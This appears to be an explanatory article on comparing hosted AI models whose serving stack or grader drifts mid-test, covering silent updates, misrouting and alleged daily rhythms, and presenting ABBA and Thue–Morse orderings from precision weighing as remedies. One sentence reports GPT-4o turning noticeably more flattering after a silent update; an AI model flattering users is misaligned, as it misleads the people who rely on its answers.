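# ABBA ordering and polynomial drift removal when comparing hosted AI models that change during the test

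## Why can testing two hosted models one after the other mislead?

ABBA ordering and polynomial drift removal are techniques for comparing two things while the conditions of the comparison change. They come from precision measurement. For example, when someone weighs two nearly equal masses, the balance's readings drift as the room warms. An evaluator who compares two artificial intelligence (AI) models over the internet has a similar problem, because the companies that run the models can change them, or the software around them, during the test.

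A hosted model is an AI model that users reach only through its provider's application programming interface (API), by sending requests to the provider's servers. Users cannot inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the software that runs it, so they can identify it only by name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) describe such a name as covering weights, standing instructions known as system prompts, retrieval tools, misuse filters, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Providers update these layers on their own schedules, often without changing the name.

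A snapshot is a model name, usually containing a date, that the provider intends to keep fixed to one version. An alias is a general name that the provider may point at newer snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved its alias chat-latest to a newer model on 6 August 2026 and again on 7 October. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Choosing a snapshot removes this source of change but leaves others. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not alter the weights behind a model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally affecting the model's behaviour slightly.

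A silent update is an unannounced change in what an API serves. In April 2025, GPT-4o became noticeably more flattering after a silent update that OpenAI rolled back within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 API endpoints checked hourly for more than four months.

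### Random error and bias

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the simplest benchmark score is the percentage of them that a model gets right. This score has random error, partly because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to suppress random choice. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the way providers batch requests together as one cause. If the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the benchmark's questions, the choice of questions adds further random error.

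Errors of this kind fall on both sides of the true value and tend to cancel in an average. The standard error is the usual measure of the error that remains. For a simple average, it is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, according to NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US standards institute. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the standard error.

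Bias is an error that has the same direction in every reading, so averaging doesn't remove it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI models graded 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine of the models met the study's standard of repeatability with a single reading, and the other three needed two. Yet the harshest and most lenient models' average marks on the same essays differed by 219 points. Repeating the calls made each model's average steadier but no closer to the human marks.

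Evaluators can reduce random variation within one snapshot of a model by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that these controls don't guarantee the provider will still be serving that snapshot tomorrow.

### Monday and Tuesday

Many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, so evaluators often have another language model grade the responses. The International Network advises using the same grader for every model in a comparison. Suppose an evaluator uses one hosted grader for both models, testing model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday. The models are equally good, and each would pass 70% of the tasks under Monday's grader. Overnight, the provider changes the grader, and the pass rate for answers of the same quality drops by 5 percentage points. A scores 70%, B scores 65%, and the evaluator reports that A is better.

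In a sense, asking more questions makes the problem worse. The following figures show the result the evaluator would typically get when the true difference is zero. They assume that each answer either passes or fails and that the random errors of the two runs are independent.

| Questions per model | Measured lead of A | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 6.6 points | −8 to 18 |
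| 1,000 | 5 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 0.7 points | 3.7 to 6.3 |

A careful evaluator would not read much into a 5-point lead on 100 questions. On 10,000 questions, the confidence interval around the same lead is narrow and excludes zero by a wide margin, but it is wrong because the average itself moved during the test. The standard error measures only the scatter of readings around their average, so it doesn't reflect that shift.

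A shift of 5 points is plausible. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini grader with another, as a provider might do behind an unchanged name, and found that scores became more lenient by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both kinds of material tested. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer graders and found that scores changed in every pair. The largest change was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, where the same essays lost 133 points out of 1,000. A school that graded one year's essays with the old version and the next year's with the new one would have seen a steep drop in scores even if the writing was just as good. Scores in another pair rose by 125 points, so an evaluator cannot assume that newer graders are stricter. Sunkavalli's comparisons were all on one platform and between versions with different names, so they show how much scores can shift but not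 how often a grader changes unannounced.

### Writing the problem down

The example fits a simple model of a score:

score = true level + drift at that moment + noise

A model's true level, written *a* for model A and *b* for model B, is the average score it would earn on these tasks, with these settings, if conditions stayed as they were at the start. Drift, *d*(*t*), is the change in expected scores by time *t* with the same tasks and settings. Noise is the random error of a single reading. The evaluator wants to estimate *a* − *b*.

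A test consists of slots, each a position in the test order that the evaluator fills with a single call, a batch of calls or a whole benchmark run. In a sequential run all of A's slots come before all of B's. Subtract B's average score from A's, and the expected result is

(*a* − *b*) + (average drift over A's slots − average drift over B's slots).

The drift was 0 on Monday and −5 on Tuesday, so the second bracket is 0 − (−5) = 5. Asking more questions did not help because the bracket does not depend on the number of questions. Drift distorts the comparison only when it affects the two sets of slots differently. If the grader had turned strict on Sunday night, both models would have lost 5 points and the difference between them would not have changed. The evaluator has some control over how drift affects each set of slots, because the evaluator chooses the order.

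The equations for A and B assume that both models have the same drift, *d*(*t*). This common drift adds the same amount to both models' scores at a given moment, as the stricter grader in the example does. A one-sided change affects only one model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the model's understanding of pictures. OpenAI advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. If someone was comparing GPT-6 Sol with another company's model on visual tasks that week, the fix could have raised Sol's score partway through the test without changing the other model's. If Sol is A, its score gains an extra term, *u*(*t*), that B's score lacks, and it becomes unclear which version of A the comparison is about.

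Even when the same grader scores both models, their scores can drift by different amounts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after the grader was changed from Mistral-Small 3.1 to version 3.2, 93% of the research proposals under review received the same score. A change like that brings the scores of good and bad work closer together, so a strong model's score and a weak model's score would change by different amounts. The assumption of a common *d*(*t*) is safest when the two models produce work of similar quality. An evaluator who doubts the assumption can have the old and new graders mark the same answers and check whether the shift is even.

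### A case from an agent benchmark

Chen (2026) ran into this problem in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The study used a benchmark in which AI agents, models that act by calling software tools, serve simulated customers of a shop. Its arms, the set-ups being compared, were language versions of the same benchmark rather than two models, but the same arithmetic applies. The agent reads a policy, a set of tool descriptions and a set of error messages. Chen translated each of these into Chinese separately and counted how often the agent collapsed, meaning that it kept sending near-empty replies without calling a tool.

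The agents collapsed in 9.81% of episodes when everything was in English, 1.76% when all three documents were in Chinese, and 0.65% when only the tool descriptions were in Chinese. Taken at face value, translating one document worked better than translating all three, by 1.11 percentage points (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.86).

However, Chen ran only the three single-document arms in the same batch and reused the English and all-Chinese results from earlier batches. The earlier batches ran at least a day before this one, and the provider offered no fixed model version, so Chen could not rule out a change on the provider's side in between.

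Chen had taken a sensible precaution, which was to pair the results. Each episode in one arm had a partner in the other with the same task, the same simulated customer, the same customer language and the same repetition number. Pairing is good practice because some tasks are harder than others. Write *q* for the amount by which a particular task raises or lowers every score. Leaving noise aside, a paired difference is then

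(*a* + *q* + drift in the first period) − (*b* + *q* + drift in the second period).

Pairing cancels *q* but not the two drift terms, because they belong to different periods. They remain in every pair, so adding more pairs does not remove them. As Chen puts it, pairing "cannot remove drift common to a period."

This matters more for small effects. A shift of about one point in the collapse rate between batches would be enough to produce the whole 1.11-point gap, while the drop from 9.81% to 0.65% would require a shift of about nine points. Chen likewise treats the link between translation and fewer collapses as supported, but the ranking of the documents as only an observation. Chen also calculates that the design had only a 17% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.11 points, which is a further reason for caution. Chen did not rerun all the arms in one period with their order reversed,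 which would have reduced the problem.

### Two remedies and what they depend on

In ABBA ordering, the evaluator takes readings in the order A, B, B, A, so both models' readings have the same average time and a steady drift adds equally to both averages. Polynomial drift removal deals with drift in the calculation instead. It estimates the difference between the models while cancelling any drift that follows a polynomial in time (a straight line, a parabola or a more flexible curve) up to a degree the evaluator chooses.

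For hosted models, both remedies cancel drift that A and B share, but not the effect of an update to A alone. The shape of the drift also matters. A low-degree polynomial describes the gradual drift of a balance in a warming room well, whereas a provider that swaps one grader for another overnight produces a jump. The number of calls the evaluator can make is another constraint, because cancelling more complicated drift can increase the standard error for the same number of readings. An evaluator limited to few calls may replace a bias of a few points with random error of the same size.

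## How do hosted models change during an evaluation?

The best-documented changes in hosted models are sudden, lasting jumps. A provider may also serve several configurations at once under one name, and the share of requests each one handles can change. The evidence that models change on a daily or weekly cycle is much weaker.

### Jumps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these numbers as a cheap way to detect changes. Every hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to each of the 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities.

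Like a model's answers, these numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the team compared averages. For each token, they averaged the log probability over 24 consecutive readings and again over the next 24. Their test statistic was

*S* = the average, over all tokens, of |earlier average − later average|.

In laboratory tests on open models, the team assessed *S* with a permutation test, which pools the readings from both periods, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split gives an *S* at least as large as the observed one. If that rarely happens, the two periods probably differ. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, one small adjustment of the model's weights.

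The team had no record of actual changes to live endpoints to check their alarms against, so they used a much stricter rule. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. Smaller updates could easily have gone undetected, so the 37 flagged changes are probably an undercount.

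A flagged change does not necessarily affect benchmark scores. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but were attached to different tokens, probably because of a superficial change in tokenization. The team asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The team watched the endpoints for a combined 42.8 endpoint-years, which gives 0.86 flagged changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance that at least one of two endpoints changes during a test of length *T* is

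1 − e^(−2*rT*).

| Assumed rate per endpoint | 1-day test | 7-day test | 30-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 a year (average of all endpoints) | 0.5% | 3% | 13% |
| 2.2 a year (Fireworks, the highest provider) | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| 0.43 a year (upper limit for OpenAI) | 0.2% | 2% | 7% |

The risk of a large jump is therefore small if an evaluator finishes within a day, but considerable if the work is spread over a month. The team flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years. Even if the true rate were 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, an observer would still see none about 5% of the time, so the table uses that rate as the upper limit.

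The average also comes from an unusual set of endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities. A newer method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output token rather than log probabilities, and its tests covered 131 endpoints. The host seems to matter as well as the model. Microsoft's Azure, which also serves OpenAI's models, had two flagged changes in 1.6 endpoint-years, at least one of them on GPT-4o.

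Aliases can move far more often than this. OpenAI moved chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, three times in 110 days, and intends to keep updating it regularly. A 30-day test would have included a move if it had started on any of more than half the days in that period.

It is harder to establish how far a jump shifts scores. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) asked GPT models to predict each material's band gap, an energy that largely determines how well the material conducts electricity. They repeated the test with the same prompts over 18 months. GPT-4o's error averaged 1.9 electronvolts, but on one test date it differed from that average by 43%. The largest deviation was 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's result to a change that OpenAI made to the endpoint on 20 November 2024.

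That explanation is doubtful. OpenAI did release a new snapshot with that date in its name, but according to *Feedback on gpt-4o-2024-11-20*, a later thread on its developer forum, the alias gpt-4o still pointed to the August snapshot. A list in another thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, gives the same target and dates from June 2025 or later, since it includes a snapshot from that month. Unless the researchers switched to the new snapshot themselves, its release should not have changed the model they were testing. The 43% also measures distance from the 18-month average, not the change between results just before and just after the supposed update. The study shows that a hosted model's score can differ greatly between test dates, but not that a silent update was responsible.

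Some jumps are temporary. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent in spring 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
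- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep responses short. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Between 4 March and 20 April, Claude Code went through five periods, each with a different combination of these changes. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The changes did not affect the API, so they would have disturbed a test of Claude Code but not one that called the models directly.

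### Several configurations under one name

A model name can also cover a mixture of configurations, with different requests reaching different ones at around the same time. Ristea and Mavroudis looked for mixtures using the system fingerprint, a code that one of OpenAI's older APIs attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100. They used one prompt, one account, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, so that only the provider's side could vary.

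Each model name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common fingerprint accounted for only 7% to 19% of that name's responses. Dated snapshots varied too. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 fingerprints.

The snapshot may have behaved in fewer than 129 different ways, because new serving software or different hardware could produce a new fingerprint code while leaving the answers practically the same. OpenAI has not published exactly what makes the fingerprint change, and it now marks the field as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the codes but did not compare benchmark scores across them.

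Model labels in consumer chat products are similarly unreliable. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated the same queries within minutes and found that the label sometimes changed between repeats. Answers with different labels were slightly less alike than answers with the same label on ChatGPT, but slightly more alike on Gemini.

The many fingerprints and the absence of flagged changes at OpenAI can both be true. The French team tracked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in the second half of 2025 and flagged no changes. OpenAI may have changed its practices before the fingerprint survey began, but the two findings would be compatible even if they came from the same month. The tracking method compares averages of 24 readings, which hardly move if a model name rotates among many configurations in stable proportions. The rotation only adds scatter, which makes the 12-standard-deviation threshold harder to reach. The tracking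 result is therefore evidence against a large, lasting shift in the average, but not against rotation.

A stable mixture of configurations does little harm if each request is assigned independently. The expected score is then a weighted average over the configurations, and the random assignment adds some random error. Problems arise when the proportions change or when related requests keep reaching the same configuration, both of which happened at Anthropic in 2025.

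Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the largest problem to 5 August, when the company began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to produce a correct answer. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average score by 0.16 points, which few evaluations could detect, while misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points. The model's name, its weights and the two kinds of server are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of requests that are misrouted.

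Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. This makes errors cluster. Take 1,000 answers at the 16% rate, with the same assumed loss of 20 points. If Anthropic's system had routed every request independently, chance differences in the number of misrouted requests would have added random error with a standard deviation of

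20 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000) = 0.23 points.

If the answers come from ten long conversations that each stay on one server, there are only ten independent draws of a server. The 1,000 in the formula becomes 10, and the standard deviation rises to 2.3 points. For a model that passes about 70% of its tasks, an evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, but the true uncertainty would be about 2.7 points once server variation is included. Agent benchmarks are especially prone to this error because one task can involve dozens of follow-up requests.

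The misrouting rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 in the same hour through different platforms could have gotten different results.

Anthropic introduced two other bugs in late August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. The other, a compiler fault that could drop the most probable token, affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to other models. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

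A provider could also route different accounts to different configurations. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by running 200 questions three times from each of three accounts on four chatbot systems. It found no statistically reliable differences between accounts. The widest gap was on ChatGPT, where the accounts' scores ranged from 90.7% to 93.9% (*p* = 0.08).

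### Daily and weekly rhythms

Demand for AI models rises during working hours and falls at night and at weekends. A provider could respond to heavy demand by using compressed versions of a model or by shortening its inputs, which might lower answer quality. Scores would then follow daily and weekly cycles, which could bias a comparison if the test order followed the same cycles.

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports daily and weekly rhythms in GPT-4o's performance. Tschisgale and Wulff gave the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same multiple-choice physics question about batteries and bulbs ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The 6,930 scores averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

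Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies. Six frequencies were statistically significant, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculated that these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averaged scores and that the combined wave varied by 0.139 from lowest to highest.

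No peak appeared at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours instead. The 21.0-hour prediction fits the data well, but the observed peak nearest 28.0 hours was at 30.9 hours. They attribute this mismatch to limited frequency resolution.

However, random error alone would produce nearly the same results. The average of ten answers, each with a standard deviation of 0.26, has a variance of 0.26² / 10 = 0.00676 even if the model never changes. In the study, the power of the six waves adds up to 0.001392. If that is 20.3% of the total variance of the averaged scores, the total is 0.00686, which is only 0.0001, or about 1.5%, more than random error would produce. A real rhythm that accounted for a fifth of the variance would have made the total much larger.

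The size of the waves is also unremarkable. Fitting waves to pure noise always gives some amplitude, and the largest of many fitted waves can look impressive. For *N* readings with standard deviation σ and *M* possible frequencies, the largest amplitude is typically about

2σ√(ln *M* / *N*).

Here σ is 0.082 (the square root of 0.00676), *N* is 693 and *M* is about 346, which gives 0.015. Tschisgale and Wulff report amplitudes between 0.0144 and 0.0165. They averaged results from shorter, overlapping stretches of the series, but noise gives nearly the same largest value with that method.

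Their significance test does not correct for the number of frequencies they examined. They set a separate threshold for each frequency, which noise would exceed 5% of the time. With about 87 frequencies, noise alone should exceed the threshold at around four of them. If the frequencies are treated as independent, noise would exceed it at six or more in roughly a quarter of such analyses.

The six strongest of the 87 frequencies hold 20.3% of the variance, and by the study's formula they would hold about 20% in pure noise. The noise figure is so high partly because the method spreads each wave over neighbouring frequencies, which makes the shares of all 87 add up to around 150%. The swing of 0.139 comes from the same six waves, so it is not independent evidence.

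These calculations do not prove that GPT-4o had no rhythm. The variance estimate is uncertain enough to allow real fluctuations with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03 on the study's scale. The study also used only one question, so it would have missed a rhythm that appeared only in other kinds of work.

A larger data set supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues recorded the time of 50,173 calls to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models between March and May 2026, through both APIs and chatbot interfaces, and compared answers to the same question at different times. Giving each hour of the day its own average explained at most an extra 0.11% of the variance in correctness for any model, and the day of the week explained at most 0.04%. Noise alone would add roughly that much, because 24 hourly averages can always fit a little of the noise.

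Still, 0.11% can matter, because single right-or-wrong answers vary so much. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it means hourly averages typically differ from the overall average by about one percentage point. Given the study's results, large daily rhythms are unlikely for these models, but an evaluator trying to detect a one-point difference cannot rule out a rhythm of similar size.

In a smaller check for *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) ran a system of GPT-4.1 agents on a particle-physics task over five days, including a weekend. The agents responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API, but the average quality of their analyses was fairly stable. The researchers typically used 16 runs per set-up, which is too few to reveal a difference of a few per cent.

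Anthropic denies that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and it also denies any intentional degradation in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). These statements concern deliberate policy, but the way a provider manages demand can also affect quality by accident. For example, the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests became much worse after a change in load balancing.

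### Slow trends

There is little evidence of slow, steady drift in hosted models. Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant linear trend in GPT-4o's scores over three months. Given the random error in their data, they would probably have detected a steady change of about 0.03 over the whole period. They tested only one snapshot on one question, and other models may behave differently.

The average score could still change gradually if a provider moves traffic to a new configuration over hours or days. Each request is served by either the old configuration or the new one, but the average moves toward the new level as the new configuration's share of requests grows. The closest documented case is Anthropic's misrouting, which grew from a small share of Sonnet 4 requests to 16% in the worst hour, two days after the change in load balancing.

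## How does the ABBA order cancel steady drift?

Laboratories have long used the ABBA order in weighing. To calibrate an unknown weight, a technician compares it with a standard (a weight of known mass) and orders the readings so that the balance's drift affects both equally.

### Double substitution

NIST's *Recommended Standard Operating Procedure for Weighing by Double Substitution* (2019) sets out four readings:

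1. the standard
2. the unknown weight
3. the unknown weight plus a small sensitivity weight
4. the standard plus the same sensitivity weight

The sensitivity weight has a known mass and shows how much mass one division of the scale represents. If adding 10 milligrams moves the reading by 50 divisions, each division is worth 0.2 milligrams. It raises readings 3 and 4 by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison. With the readings written as O₁ to O₄, the unknown weight exceeds the standard by

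[(O₂ − O₁) + (O₃ − O₄)] / 2 scale divisions.

NIST tells technicians to take the readings at regular intervals, using a stopwatch or similar timer. It also allows them to put the unknown weight first and last, which reduces handling of the standard.

The two brackets in the formula are two measurements of the same difference. Each laboratory sets a limit on how far apart they may be, commonly two standard deviations of the balance or ten scale divisions. If they differ by more, the technician rejects all four readings and starts again.

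*Note on the Choice of a Sensitivity Weight In Precision Weighing* (Davis, 1987) points out that even spacing removes steady drift from the comparison but not from the sensitivity measurement. The simple estimate of the sensitivity weight's effect, O₃ − O₂, includes one interval of drift. The combination (O₁ − 3O₂ + 3O₃ − O₄) / 2 removes that drift.

Benchmark scores are already in percentage points, so an AI comparison usually doesn't need a sensitivity weight. But a hosted grader's scale can stretch or shrink, as it did when a new version of Mistral-Small gave nearly all research proposals the same mark. ABBA cancels drift that adds the same amount to both scores, but it doesn't correct a change in scale. Having the grader re-mark two stored answers of clearly different quality during the test would serve roughly the same purpose as a sensitivity weight.

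### The arithmetic

Two adjacent slots in which A and B receive the same task form a pair, and four consecutive slots in the order A, B, B, A form a block. Number the slots 0 to 3 and let the drift add *r* points per slot. Leaving out noise, the readings are

*a*, *b* + *r*, *b* + 2*r*, *a* + 3*r*.

A's average is *a* + 1.5*r* and B's is *b* + 1.5*r*. Subtracting B's average from A's leaves *a* − *b*, whatever the value of *r*, so the evaluator does not need to know how fast the scores are drifting.

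In the following example, A's true level is 73, B's is 70, and the drift adds 1 point per slot.

| Order | Readings | A's average | B's average | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 73, 74, 72, 73 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 1 |
| ABAB | 73, 71, 75, 73 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| ABBA | 73, 71, 72, 76 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 3 |

Only ABBA gives the true difference of 3. ABAB leaves some drift in the result because B always comes one slot after A. *Drift Eliminating Designs for Non-Simultaneous Comparison Calibrations* (Doiron, 1993) also compares ABAB with ABBA, using gage blocks, which are length standards.

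The ABBA readings also show the drift. A leads by 2 points in the first pair and by 4 in the second, and half the difference between those leads is the drift of 1 point per slot. With real scores, noise would add error to this estimate, but averaging over many blocks would reduce it.

For any drift *d*, the error in one block is

[(*d*₃ − *d*₂) − (*d*₁ − *d*₀)] / 2,

where the subscripts are slot numbers. This is half the difference between the drift within the second pair and the drift within the first. Under a steady drift, the two pairs must therefore take equally long, but the pause between them can have any length. If the last reading in the example came one slot late, it would be 77 instead of 76 and the measured difference would be 3.5. If the whole second pair came late, the result would still be 3.

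The two consecutive B measurements need some care. Doiron warns that operators who have to measure a block twice in a row are tempted to leave it in place, which upsets the timing. In their guide for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Davidson, Potgieter and Gabelaia (2026) want the two B weighings to be independent, so on a typical electronic balance the operator must take the weight off the pan and put it back. For a hosted model, the equivalent is to make B's second call a fresh request rather than a follow-up in the same conversation. Under Anthropic's sticky routing, for example, a follow-up was likely to reach the same faulty server.

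### Curved drift and longer sequences

ABBA does not fully cancel a drift that speeds up or slows down. Suppose the common drift is *k* times the square of the slot number, so it adds 0, *k*, 4*k* and 9*k* in the four slots. A's readings gain 4.5*k* on average and B's gain 2.5*k*, which leaves an error of 2*k* in the difference between them.

A second block in the opposite order, BAAB, has an error of −2*k*. It starts four slots later, but that only adds a constant and a steady drift to the curve, and the block cancels both. The eight-slot sequence ABBABAAB therefore removes quadratic drift as well as steady drift, because the squares of A's slot numbers (0, 3, 5 and 6) and of B's (1, 2, 4 and 7) both add up to 70.

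Physicists used this sequence in a neutron experiment described in *High-Efficiency Resonant RF Spin Rotator with Broad Phase Space Acceptance* (2007). They switched the neutrons' spin in the order + − − + − + + − to cancel linear and quadratic drift in the efficiency of their detectors. *The Prouhet-Tarry-Escott Problem and Generalized Thue-Morse Sequences* (Bolker, Offner and colleagues, 2013) applies the sequence to a carafe of coffee that is stronger towards the bottom. Someone who wants two cups of equal strength can fill cups A and B with four pours in the order ABBA, or eight in the order ABBABAAB.

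The general rule is to write down a sequence and then append a copy with A and B exchanged:

- A
- AB
- ABBA
- ABBABAAB
- ABBABAABBAABABBA

Each time the sequence is doubled, it cancels drift of one higher degree. The second half repeats the first half *n* slots later with the labels exchanged, so the total error is the error that the first half alone would have under the drift *d*(*s*) − *d*(*s* + *n*). Subtracting a shifted copy of a polynomial from the original lowers its degree by one; for example, *s*² − (*s* + *n*)² contains no *s*² term. If the first half cancels linear drift, the doubled sequence therefore cancels quadratic drift.

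The French mathematician Eugène Prouhet found this pattern, now called the Thue–Morse sequence, in 1851. *Double L-values of Negative Weight Admitting Series Representations* (2026) states that a sequence of 2^*l* slots cancels every power of the slot number from 0 to *l* − 1. Four slots therefore cancel constant and linear drift, eight also cancel quadratic drift, and sixteen also cancel cubic drift.

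Longer sequences also take more time at a fixed spacing, so the drift has longer to depart from a simple curve. A drift of *c* times the slot number cubed still leaves an error of −12*c* after eight slots. A jump is not a polynomial, so doubling the sequence is not guaranteed to cancel it.

### ABA or ABBA?

Three readings are enough to cancel a steady drift, because in the order A, B, A, the average time of the two A readings is the time of the B reading. Under the quadratic drift above, ABA has an error of *k*, half that of ABBA, because it takes less time.

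Its disadvantage is random error. Let each reading have noise with variance σ². The variance of a difference between two averages is the sum of their variances:

- ABBA: σ²/2 + σ²/2 = σ² for four readings
- ABA: σ²/2 + σ² = 1.5σ² for three readings

A total of *N* readings makes *N*/4 ABBA blocks or *N*/3 ABA groups. The variance of the final average is 4σ²/*N* for ABBA and 4.5σ²/*N* for ABA, which is 9/8 as large. ABBA's variance is the minimum for *N* readings because ABBA divides them equally between the two objects.

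*Removal of zero-point drift from AB data and the statistical cost* (Swanson and Schlamminger, 2010) expresses the penalty as a statistical cost, the relative increase in standard error over a plain average of the same number of readings. This cost is 0 for ABBA and about 6% for ABA. If two models each pass about 70% of their tasks and the random errors are independent, 1,200 calls would give a standard error for the difference in pass rates of about 2.65 points with ABBA and 2.81 points with ABA. ABA would need 1,350 calls to match ABBA's precision.

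Much of this loss of efficiency disappears if neighbouring groups share readings. In the sequence ABABA, the middle A can end the first ABA group and begin the second. Gläser (2001), in *Measurement Uncertainties and Efficiencies Using Correlated and Un-correlated Cycles of Comparison Measurements*, calculates the efficiency of each scheme (the minimum possible variance divided by the actual variance). Separate ABA groups have an efficiency of 0.889, however many readings there are. Overlapping groups reach 0.968 with 15 readings and 0.995 with 105. Separate ABBA blocks have an efficiency of 1.

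Overlapping ABA groups share readings, so they are not independent. If an evaluator applied the usual standard-error formula to them, the true uncertainty would be about 16% larger than the reported one. *Cycles of comparison measurements, uncertainties and efficiencies* (Gläser, 2000) derives the correction for any such cycle.

Swanson and Schlamminger cite that paper and earlier work by Sutton and Clarkson for measurement patterns that cancel linear and higher-order drift. But they prefer plain alternation with a correction afterwards, partly because an ABBA pattern has to be fixed in advance.

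### What counts as a slot

Metrologists developed these designs for physical instruments, so the case for using them on hosted models is based on the arithmetic, not on trials with such models. The evaluator mainly has to decide how much testing to do in each slot.

Slot length matters because it sets the length of a block, and ABBA needs the drift to be nearly linear only within each block. Doiron reports that the drift in NIST's gage-block laboratory is linear to within 5 nanometres over five to ten minutes, and that the staff choose comparisons short enough to fit that time.

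If the drift contains a term *qt*², where *t* is time, and the slots are *h* hours apart, that term causes the same error, 2*qh*², in every ABBA block. Repeating the block reduces random error but leaves this error unchanged. Halving the time between slots divides it by four.

Suppose the provider of a shared grader moves its traffic to a more lenient version over eight hours, quickly at first and then more slowly. Both models' expected scores rise by *t* − *t*²/16 points after *t* hours, or 4 points by the end. The evaluator has the same eight hours and the same number of calls in each case below.

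| Order | Length of a slot | Error in A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential run | 4 hours | −2 points |
| One ABBA block | 2 hours | −0.5 points |
| ABAB, sixteen pairs | 15 minutes | −0.125 points |
| Eight ABBA blocks | 15 minutes | −0.008 points |

Running ABBA with a full two-hour benchmark run in each slot works worse than alternating the models every 15 minutes. Combining short slots with the ABBA order works best, and neither requires extra calls.

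Physicists on the Q_weak experiment compared detector signals for two spin directions of a particle beam, using a four-step pattern that removed linear drift. According to *The Q_weak Experimental Apparatus* (2014), they raised the switching rate from 30 to 960 times a second, which made relatively slow random fluctuations look almost linear within each group of four steps. By the formula above, switching 32 times as fast makes the error from a given curvature about a thousand times smaller.

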